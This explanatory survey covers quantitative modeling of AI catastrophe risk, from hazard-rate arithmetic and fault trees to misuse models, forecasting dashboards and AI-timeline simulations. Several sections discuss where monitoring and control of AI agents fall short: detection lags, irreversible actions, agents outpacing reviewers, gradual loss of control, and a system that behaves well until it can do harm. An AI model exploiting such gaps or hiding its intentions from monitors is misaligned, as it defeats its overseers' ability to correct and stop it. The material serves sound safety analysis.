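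An earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), gives two reasons why faster progress can help. Humanity spends less time at each level of technology, and it sooner becomes rich enough to pay for safety. Goff (2025), summarizing that version, explains the first reason with a graph of the hazard over time. The total risk depends on the area under the curve, and faster progress shrinks that area by squeezing the curve horizontally.

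Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year for the next 50 years, then 1 percent a year for another 50, and then zero. The total risk is 42 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, each period lasts 25 years and the total risk is 24 percent. But all of that risk falls within the first 50 years, when the risk would otherwise have been 5 percent. In this example, faster progress improves humanity's long-run chances but makes the next 50 years much more dangerous. Goff notes that faster progress can even shorten civilization's life expectancy.

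Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider "transition risk", which corresponds to Gan's step hazard and comes from the experiments that advance technology. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they explain that doing the same experiments sooner leaves this risk unchanged. The risk increases, however, if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, perhaps because people have less time to check each result. Faster growth then adds transition risk while reducing state risk, and some intermediate speed is safest.

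The table gives an example in which doubling the speed halves the cumulative state risk and doubles the cumulative transition risk.

| Speed of progress | State risk | Transition risk | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present speed | 0.40 | 0.025 | 35% |
| Present speed | 0.20 | 0.05 | 22% |
| Twice the present speed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Four times the present speed | 0.05 | 0.20 | 22% |
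| Eight times the present speed | 0.025 | 0.40 | 35% |

The safest speed here is twice the present one. With other numbers it could be lower than the present one, but it is never zero as long as there is some state risk.

Gan's model uses the same accounting, and slower research also raises the risk in it if safety research achieves nothing. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, protection comes from technology and wealth, so slowing everything down also delays protection, whereas in Gan's model it comes from months of safety research, which can continue while capability research is paused. The 2024 paper is about accelerating every sector equally, so its result doesn't apply directly to a policy that slows only the dangerous part. But if safety researchers need stronger AI models to make progress, pausing capability research would also slow safety research, and the argument for speed would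 be somewhat stronger.

A pause can lower the risk in Gan's model even if nobody learns anything from it. The lab's compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later passes faster through the levels with the highest state hazard. A 12-month pause at the start reduces the risk by almost 5 percentage points. This result assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If step hazard rises more than proportionally, as in the table, the faster progress after the pause could add more risk than the pause removed.

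### The time of perils

Faster progress reduces the chance of eventual catastrophe only if the hazard is low at some later level of technology. If the hazard stayed at 1 percent a year at every level, catastrophe would eventually be certain, however fast technology advanced. The argument for faster progress therefore depends on a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by a much safer one.

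Aschenbrenner (2020) models a society that divides its scientists between work that raises consumption and work that improves safety. In the model, risk rises with growth at first, then falls because richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

This effect can be strong. Suppose the value of a year of life is 2 − 1/c, where c is consumption. When consumption doubles from 1 to 2, the value of a year of life rises from 1 to 1.5, and a small increase in consumption becomes worth a quarter as much as before. People would then give up six times as much consumption for the same small reduction in risk, which is three times as large a share of their consumption.

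David Thorstad, the philosopher who wrote *High risk, low reward*, considers this the best argument for a time of perils but isn't persuaded by it. According to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper, he objects that Aschenbrenner's model ties risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. If so, the model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall. A rich society might gladly give up some luxury for safety and still develop an engineered virus or an AI system that it can't control.

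The argument also assumes that someone acts on society's willingness to pay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a planner who buys more safety as wealth grows, but competing companies may not behave that way. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a common rule that best serves the labs' joint interests lengthens the takeoff from 18 to 69 months and reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 percent. Each lab would benefit if all followed the rule, but each still gains by going faster than the others, and wealth alone would not remove that incentive.

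Thorstad's objection about consumption does not apply to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's other route to safety, technological solutions. New technology could remove a danger directly, as a vaccine does, even if people became no more willing to pay for safety. But protective technologies would have to outpace dangerous ones, and past experience with technology may be a poor guide to whether they will.

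It also matters how far the risk falls and how soon. In the example from *High risk, low reward*, the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries. The expected future is about 640 centuries if the risk then falls to 0.1 percent per century, but only about 65 if it falls to 1 percent and about seven if it falls to 10 percent. If the risk falls to 0.1 percent only after twenty centuries, the expected future is about 15 centuries. Someone who expects a very long future therefore has to argue that the risk will fall steeply and soon, and Aschenbrenner's curve by itself shows only that it eventually declines.

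### A risk that monitoring cannot reduce

A model with many changing parts can still contain a hazard that never changes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models AI agents that trade, make payments or write code. An agent's behavior drifts over time and can switch into a harmful mode without anyone seeing it. Monitors check the agent at intervals, and a controller can slow it down, undo its actions or stop it.

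When harm builds up gradually, whether monitors can stop it depends on how quickly they detect it and react. In one example, a trading agent starts taking on too much debt and will break its limit in 20 seconds. Monitors that check it every tenth of a second detect the problem and react in about 3.6 seconds on average, soon enough to stop it. If they check every 30 seconds, the agent breaks the limit long before they have enough evidence to act.

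Some actions are irreversible the moment they happen, such as sending a payment that nobody can recall. Nagaraj and Lee assume that these occur at a constant rate Λ, which depends only on what the agent is able to do and not on anything the monitors or the controller do. The probability of at least one such event in a period of length T is then

1 − e^(−ΛT),

however many monitors there are and however quickly they react. If Λ is 0.01 a year, the risk over ten years is 9.5 percent with one monitor or with a thousand. Only prevention lowers it, for example by taking away the agent's access to payments before it starts work.

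This conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption. Nagaraj and Lee present it that way, and defend the assumption by arguing that a controller can't react in time to an instantaneous event. Their argument is convincing for a payment that comes without warning, but less so if the agent usually misbehaves visibly first. Suppose an agent makes irreversible mistakes only in its harmful mode, at a rate of 0.1 an hour, and monitors always detect that mode within an hour and shut the agent down. Each episode then has at most a 9.5 percent chance of causing such a mistake, whereas an agent left running would eventually make one.

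Nagaraj and Lee also point out that the assumption fails if an action takes time to become final. A bank could hold large payments for a day, which would give monitors a chance to cancel bad ones. They classify such a delay as prevention because someone has to build it into the system before the agent starts work. But monitors still have to catch the bad payment, so prevention and monitoring can depend on each other in practice.

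Gan's model has no such floor, since enough safety knowledge can bring the hazard arbitrarily close to zero. Adding one would raise the risk even during the takeoff. If there were a hazard of 0.01 a month that safety research could not reduce, the risk over the 30 months of learn-then-replay would be about 32 percent instead of 8 percent.

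## How risk engineers handle time and feedback

Nuclear engineers have to estimate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened, in plants where pumps break, crews repair them and operators react to alarms. Their standard tools, fault trees and event trees, are mostly static. Engineers can add time and feedback, but the resulting models need more data and computing power. The problem is harder for AI because there is less data and the systems change faster.

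### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with a triggering event and works forward through the safeguards, with a branch for the success or failure of each one. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backward to its causes. It joins the causes with AND gates, where all of them must occur, and OR gates, where one is enough.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers, and about 20 times a year the agent issues a command that would delete customer data. A filter should block the command. If it doesn't, a human reviewer should reject it. If the reviewer approves it, the company can restore the data from either of two backup copies.

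Fault trees give the probabilities for the filter and the backups. The filter fails if it is offline (1 percent) or misjudges a bad command (4 percent), so its probability of failure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.96, or 4.96 percent. The backups fail only if both copies are unusable. If each copy independently has a 10 percent chance of being unusable, the chance that both are is 1 percent. Suppose the reviewer misses 20 percent of bad commands.

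| Outcome | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks the command | 20 × 0.9504 | 19.0 |
| Reviewer rejects it | 20 × 0.0496 × 0.8 | 0.79 |
| Data deleted, then restored | 20 × 0.0496 × 0.2 × 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Data lost for good | 20 × 0.0496 × 0.2 × 0.01 | 0.002 |

The company would lose data for good about once in 500 years. The trees also show which improvements help most. Halving the reviewer's misses would halve the losses, while a third independent backup copy would cut them to a tenth.

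*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of these methods to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events that engineers could observe, estimated the probability of each, and combined the estimates.

### Adding order, repair and reactions

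The calculation assumes that each safeguard's failure rate stays the same whatever happens to the others. Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, describe a common exception: when several machines share a load and some of them stop, another takes over their work and becomes more likely to fail. This could also happen to the reviewer. When the filter is offline, every command reaches the reviewer, who might then miss 60 percent of the bad ones instead of 20 percent. Deletions would then rise from 0.20 to 0.28 a year.

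Shared causes of failure also raise the risk of losing every backup. If two backup copies each have a 10 percent chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 percent. If 2 of those 10 percentage points come from a fault that disables both copies, the chance rises to 2.7 percent.

Ordinary fault trees also don't represent the order of events within a gate. Suppose an alarm warns staff when a backup copy breaks. The break goes unnoticed only if the alarm fails first, because otherwise the alarm has already gone off. An AND gate counts both orders, but a dynamic fault tree has gates that count only the harmful one. If the alarm and the copy are equally likely to fail first, the AND gate gives twice the true risk.

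Engineers often represent repair with a Markov model, which lists the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. Suppose each of two backup copies works for 90 days on average before it breaks, and an engineer takes ten days on average to fix it. Each copy is then broken 10 percent of the time. If each copy has its own engineer, both are broken 1 percent of the time, as in the fault tree. If one engineer repairs both, a broken copy sometimes has to wait, and both are broken about 2 percent of the time.

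Human actions are harder to include in an event tree. A branch can show whether a reviewer succeeds or fails at a set task, but people also do things that are not on the tree. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water because misleading readings led them to believe that the system held too much water.

Simulation-based, or dynamic, probabilistic risk assessment follows an accident and people's actions through time. Suppose the agent starts deleting records and would finish in an hour. Staff notice after 20 minutes on average, with a constant chance each minute, and need another 15 minutes to stop it. They are too late if they take more than 45 minutes to notice, which has probability e^(−45/20), or about 11 percent. If the agent would finish in half an hour instead, the probability rises to about 47 percent.

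An analyst could work out these figures by hand and enter them in an ordinary event tree. This is much harder if the staff and the agent react to each other, for instance if staff disconnect one server and the agent moves to another. A simulation can model each action and response in sequence.

### What the extra detail costs

A Markov model of 20 parts that each either work or don't has over a million states, and one of 30 parts has over a billion. Simulating rare events is also slow. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within about 10 percent takes around 100 million runs, unless engineers use methods that concentrate on dangerous cases. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds that modelers can rarely observe the rates that Markov models need.

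As a compromise, Tolo and Andrews propose that engineers build a detailed model only for the parts that depend on one another, then put the resulting joint probabilities back into the ordinary tree. If three of 30 parts are interdependent, the Markov model has eight states instead of a billion. In the backup example, the only change to the tree would be replacing 1 percent with 2 percent.

Many analysts and regulators instead keep the simple trees and choose pessimistic assumptions to be safe. Tolo and Andrews object that nobody then knows how pessimistic the result is, or whether it is pessimistic at all. Ignoring the order of events doubled the estimated risk in the alarm example, while ignoring the wait for repairs halved it in the backup example. Leaving out time can therefore make an estimate too high or too low, as it can in the simpler static models of AI risk.

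Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. The company in the example could take away the agent's permission to touch the backups, which would remove one way of losing them without the need to estimate its probability. It is much harder to guarantee how an AI model itself will behave, because developers train its behavior instead of specifying it.

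### Adapting risk assessment to AI

Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern AI systems don't divide easily into parts like these. The systems may also find new ways to fail, such as meeting an objective in a way their designers did not expect. The paper concludes that assessors have to consider a "time-varying failure surface" instead of a fixed list of faults.

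Their method starts from the system's capabilities, knowledge and access. Assessors trace paths from these features to harms to society, and record their evidence and assumptions. They estimate likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, because they lack the data for precise numbers.

The uncertainty grows quickly when assessors multiply several such estimates. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the likelihood of a harmful scenario is the chance that a dangerous capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it, times the chance that the misuse causes harm. If each of these is between 1 and 10 percent, the product could be anything from one in a million to one in a thousand. Wide bands can also hide progress, because a safeguard could cut a risk from 8 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 without moving it to a lower band. Although the method takes into account that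 AI systems change, each assessment describes the system at one time, so assessors have to repeat it when the system changes.

### A worked example of AI-assisted crime

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, aim for more precise estimates. They multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They then compare the result with a baseline in which attackers use little or no AI.

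The table applies this to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The numbers are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of getting in with a fake email | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of getting in through a software flaw | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of getting in either way | 28% | 44% |
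| Chance of then locking the files | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that the victim has no usable backup | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the whole attempt succeeds | 7% | 13.2% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $70 million | $285 million |

Either way of getting in is enough, so the two form an OR gate, and their combined probability without AI is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The remaining steps must all succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Although none of the four main factors doubles, together they raise the expected damage fourfold.

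In a real application, most of the figures for AI come from experts. Interviewers describe a test task and ask the experts to suppose that it is the hardest task an AI model can solve. They then ask how likely each step of an attack would be to succeed, and repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. They discuss their answers and revise them. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work.

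A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the answers. For quantities such as damage, it uses a distribution whose average is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the most likely value and a and b are the lowest and highest possible values. If the damage is most likely $1 million but could range from $0.5 million to $10.5 million, the average is $2.5 million. A small chance of very large damage can therefore affect the average more than the most likely value does.

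Each run draws all its values from the estimates of one randomly chosen expert. Bates's simulation of Carlsmith's argument instead mixed different people's answers, which can change the result. Suppose one expert expects 50 attacks with a 5 percent chance of success, and another expects 200 with a 20 percent chance. Keeping each expert's answers together gives an average of about 21 successful attacks, while mixing them gives about 16.

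Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine types of cyberattack. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one type, and AI models simulating experts gave estimates on a larger scale. For seven of the nine attack types, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated damage above the baseline. No single factor was the main cause across the attacks. The AI estimators predicted less total risk than the human experts and were more certain, and both differences grew as the test tasks became harder. The paper advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

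The estimates cover one year. Murray and colleagues used a static model because they had little data and the period was short. They acknowledge that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, an effect the model doesn't include. If the higher success rate in the ransomware example attracted twice as many groups, the expected damage would be $570 million instead of $285 million, unless the experts had already allowed for this in their estimates.

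### How evidence changes an estimate

SaferAI's calculation uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of events joined by arrows, with a table for each event that gives its probability for every combination of the events that influence it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also recommends these networks, partly because analysts can update the estimates as evidence arrives. The paper illustrates this with phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away passwords or other information.

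Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a new AI model would greatly help attackers. They put the chance of a major attack this year at 10 percent if the model would greatly help attackers and 2 percent if it wouldn't. The model then passes a hacking test. A model that greatly helps attackers would pass this test 90 percent of the time, and any other model would pass it 30 percent of the time. Later, a study with human volunteers finds no benefit from using the model. The chance of that result is 20 percent if the model greatly helps attackers and 80 percent if it doesn't.

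| Evidence so far | Chance that the model greatly helps attackers | Chance of a major attack this year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3.6% |
| Model passes the test | 43% | 5.4% |
| Study then finds no benefit | 16% | 3.3% |

The estimate rises and falls, but the model's structure is static. The arrows and the 10 and 2 percent in its tables stay the same throughout. If companies strengthened their defenses after the first result, the 10 percent would be too high, and someone would have to change it in the table because further testing of the AI model would not correct it.

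Events can also make a network's structure out of date. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month. By November, investigators at Anthropic had found a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own. A network built around people who ask AI for help would have missed much of what mattered in the second case, however often analysts updated its probabilities.

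The arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network can't form a loop, so the network can't directly represent feedback, such as a high risk leading to new defenses that then lower that risk. Modelers can get around this by giving each month its own copy of every event, so that risk in January affects defenses in February, which affect risk in March. But an event with ten yes-or-no influences needs a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations, and separate copies for each month add many more connections to estimate.

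### What a workshop of 22 experts left open

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. One problem it describes is that most current models are snapshots of one likely attack against an assumed set of defenses. Real attackers and defenders adapt to each other, both during an attack and from month to month.

Modelers could represent change over time directly or keep a static model and update it often. The work required by the first option grows quickly. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and giving each parameter a separate value for every month of the year raises this to 7,140. For the second option, the participants worried that the field has too few people to make frequent updates. They generally agreed that important events, such as a much more capable AI model or a new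 kind of attack, should trigger an update, but they did not agree on how often updates should happen.

Validation is a deeper problem. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to help prevent haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model instead. For example, a randomized trial could measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers, and modelers could compare the result with their estimate for that step. That comparison would check one number in the table for ransomware, but not whether the table includes all the important steps.

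Like Carlsmith's chain, models of selected scenarios may give only a lower bound on the risk. This makes them more useful for choosing between safeguards than for certifying that a system is safe. Two models might estimate yearly damage at $100 million and $1 billion but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. Such agreement is weaker evidence if both models share a mistaken assumption. AI models used in place of experts raise a similar worry, because they may resemble the systems whose risks they estimate.

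### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Some safety researchers think risk analysis shouldn't start from chains of failures, because accidents often arise from how parts interact, even when each part works as intended. Suppose a company keeps its backups for 30 days and audits its data every 60 days. An AI agent makes a subtle change that starts corrupting some records at a random time between audits. In half of such cases, the company will have deleted the last good copy before the audit finds the error. The data is then lost even though the backups and the audit both worked, because the gap between audits is longer than the time the company keeps its backups.

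Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply this view to AI agents that write code inside the company that developed them. They define loss of control as the point where people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They reject fault and event trees because control could be lost gradually, without a clear triggering event. They also see no sound basis for probabilities, because no catastrophic cases have occurred and there is no standard list of steps leading to one.

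One method risk engineers use, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts diagram who or what controls each process, what actions each controller can take and what feedback it receives. They then look for ways an action could be unsafe, such as by coming too late. At the company Carlucci and colleagues describe, monitoring can take 30 minutes to flag a problem. An agent that makes one change a minute could make 30 before anyone reacts, and a faster agent could make hundreds, even though the monitor works as specified.

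A related method for finding gaps in companies' published safety plans produced about 50 findings. For example, public documents identify someone who can expand the use of an AI system before an audit, but nobody who can cut it back. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have assigned such responsibilities without announcing them.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to create danger. For instance, busy reviewers might start relying on summaries from an automated monitor. Two independent checks would gradually become one, without anyone breaking a rule. A fault tree built before this change would still multiply the two checks' failure rates as if they were independent.

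The study does not show how likely any of these problems are. It describes a generic company reconstructed from public documents, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts could find different hazards. The methods are better at finding dangers than at measuring them. Once analysts know about an interaction, they can often add it to a quantitative model, as with the 50 percent chance of losing the corrupted data. The two approaches therefore differ more in how analysts discover what belongs in the model than in the arithmetic.

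### Estimates that refresh continually

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a model that estimates an AI system's risk throughout its use. It predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens, and infers hidden changes that could explain the difference. One hidden state changes quickly, with the system's normal activity. Three others change slowly and represent the risk from the system's datasets, hardware and AI model. A single odd answer should mostly affect the fast state, while a lasting change in behavior should raise the estimate for one of the slow ones.

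CENTRY includes feedback because its estimates affect how the system uses its data, hardware and models. Each source of risk has a budget, but the limit applies to the total. With budgets of 2, 3 and 5 units, estimated risks of 1, 2 and 6 would be acceptable, even though the third is over its own budget.

Banerjee and Raju call the division into three sources a first approximation. Behavior alone may not reveal which source is responsible, and risks from human oversight or outside tools need separate terms. The model also can't measure expected harm directly, so someone has to decide how its ratings correspond to real damage. If an AI system behaved well until it had a chance to do harm, CENTRY would have little earlier evidence to detect.

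The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) updates its estimates weekly without an explicit model of how disaster would happen. Four leading AI models search the web and forecast the chance of various catastrophes, and a public dashboard shows their median forecast. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the first forecasts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 0.01 percent within a year, 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100.

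These figures imply a hazard that rises and then falls.

| Period | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 0.01% |
| September 2027 to the end of 2030 | 0.14% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% |

A constant hazard that matched the 2030 forecast would give 2.6 percent by 2050, less than half of AIRO's figure. The AI models' forecasts therefore resemble a "time of perils", although nobody built one into the method.

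The forecasts also depend on how quickly AI improves. When they assumed faster progress over the next six months than each model had predicted, the estimated risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.7 percent.

The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while a panel of human experts gave 2 percent on a similar question. It is hard to know how much weight to give these estimates. The institute reports that an AI model matched top human forecasters on its benchmark in July 2026, but that result doesn't show how well models forecast unprecedented catastrophes decades away.

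The median forecast can also change when nothing in the world has changed, because AIRO replaces its forecasters as better AI models appear. Suppose the two middle forecasts were 5.5 and 6.5 percent, for a median of 6 percent. If a new model that forecast 7.5 percent replaced Claude Opus 5, the median would rise to 7 percent. Someone watching the dashboard could mistake this for an increase in risk.

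## Simulations of AI development and what they add

The weekly AIRO forecasts give probabilities without tracing the events that would lead to a disaster. A simulation follows events step by step, so modelers can change one detail, such as the length of a pause, and see how it affects later events. The AI Futures Project, which supplied Gan's 75 percent example, has built a simulation that estimates when AI will reach certain levels of ability. Other models show how competition between developers, or people's responses to accidents, can change the risk.

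### How a simulation works

A simulation has state variables, which describe the situation at one moment, and update rules, which calculate the next state from the current one. When modelers don't know the value of a quantity, they use the Monte Carlo method, as Bates did, and draw a new random value for it in each run.

Take a project that needs 60 units of research. Its staff complete one unit a month, and AI adds more in proportion to the progress so far. If the project has completed x units, a month later it has completed

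x + 1 + ax.

The project takes 60 months if a is 0, 29 months if a is 0.05, and 21 months if a is 0.1, because a higher a means early progress speeds up later progress more. If the three values are equally likely, the average duration is about 37 months, but a single run with the average value of a gives 29. Modelers therefore can't rely on one run with their best guesses. Even many runs cover only the uncertainty modelers include, so they won't show whether AI's help depends on something other than past progress.

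### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a leading AI company. The model's inputs include the growth of the company's compute and research staff, and METR's time horizons. It combines training compute and software efficiency into "effective compute", so three times the compute and twice the efficiency together count as a sixfold increase. To estimate how much effective compute would fully automate coding, the group extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons and guessed how long a horizon full automation would require.

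The simulation has three stages. AI first takes over coding, which lets the company run experiments faster. It then matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Finally, AI does all the research and may improve itself until it reaches superintelligence. Throughout, better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, but good ideas become harder to find and experiments still need compute.

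The speed of the last stage depends on which effect is stronger. If AI's boost to research takes six months to double, and each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take 19 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take 13 years. In the December 2025 version, the median ratio between successive doubling times was 1.2 when counting only improvements in research taste. The ratio was below 1 in 38 percent of runs and below 0.7 in 17 percent. Growing compute and better coding make progress faster than these ratios alone imply.

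The forecasters also adjust the results by judgment. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, got a median date of late 2030 for fully automated coding when he ran the model with his own settings. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. His final forecast gave a 10 percent chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance of one after 2085.

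### Criticism of the AI 2027 model

An earlier model supported Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. The computational physicist titotal examined the model's code and assumptions in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Much of the criticism concerned "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Critics also objected that the model lacked uncertainty ranges for some of its most influential parameters.

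The table shows why the form of the curve matters. In one column, every doubling takes five months. In the other, the first doubling takes 5.8 months, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

| Doublings of the time horizon | Months needed, constant pace | Months needed, shrinking intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 | 40 | 33 |
| 20 | 100 | 51 |
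| No limit | Never completed | 58 |

The curves differ by only about a month after two doublings and agree after four, so noisy data from the first 20 months might not distinguish them, although they later differ by years. The starting point and the required horizon also matter much less on the second curve. Going from 8 doublings to 20 makes the tasks 4,096 times as long, which adds 60 months on the first curve but only 18 on the second.

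*The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, also doubted superexponential growth, and its author had set the probability of such growth to about zero when trying out the code. The AI Futures Project's main defense of the assumption is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the measured horizon must at some point become infinite. This is a reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but it doesn't determine when or how sharply.

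Lifland also defended publishing an imperfect model, arguing that doing so opens the reasoning behind a forecast to criticism. He released a revised version in June 2025, which titotal said answered some of the objections but left most unanswered. A larger revision in December moved the date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031 with median settings.

About two years of that shift came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug that exaggerated the speed-up. Updated parameters, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments each added about a year. The group said these changes to the model had affected its views more than new evidence had.

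This is an example of structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a model's form rather than its parameter values. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also helped build the model, found that switching to constant doubling times moved his date for automated coding from 2029 to 2034. With the shorter doubling times of recent years, the same switch gave 2030. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that it was unclear which time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be. They added two other ways to set that threshold, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

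### Revisions up to November 2026

The forecasts have moved in both directions.

| Date | Reason for the change | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Original model | Superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028 |
| December 2025 | Weaker feedback and slower growth in inputs | Same milestone about three to five years later |
| April 2026 | New evidence | Kokotajlo's date for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
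| August 2026 | Revenue and programmers' speed added | Slightly earlier dates |
| November 2026 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic | AI that can replace all human AI researchers, likely in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the April change. The much larger November change followed a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November had been under 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of the group's model.

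The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of between a factor of 1.3 and a factor of 3. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that speed-up on a multiplicative scale, its contribution could be a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4.

To update the forecast, the group kept only the simulation runs that matched the 1.7 figure. In half of these runs, AI could replace all human AI researchers by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the simulation's dates became later, because this requirement ruled out many runs with faster growth.

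Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from new evidence if the model has the right form. But of 10,000 runs from the August forecast, fewer than 400 would have reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The new forecast therefore relies on a small set of unusual runs, which may match the measurement for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues examined several possible explanations for the model's error but came to no strong conclusion.

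They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Progress in other fields might still be slow if, for example, data are hard to collect there. Tadepalli also thinks that extra compute for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. If AI accounted for only half of a twofold speed-up, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.7.

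The trend in time horizons is also disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so a simulation could reproduce METR's trend perfectly and still overestimate what AI can do inside a company.

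### Why a six-week delay becomes two or three days

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the group's model of AI development, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

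The delay is short because other research continues. Staff can keep using existing models to write code, run experiments and improve training methods. If research were 5 to 7 percent slower for six weeks without the new model, the company would lose about 2 to 3 days of progress. Improvements made in the meantime can also go into the delayed model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this an "algorithmic overhang" and prefers delaying the internal use of new models to delaying their training.

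The group's estimates for other measures are much larger.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by 6 weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Wait 60–90 days before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
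| Limit capability research to 15 percent of compute | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year |

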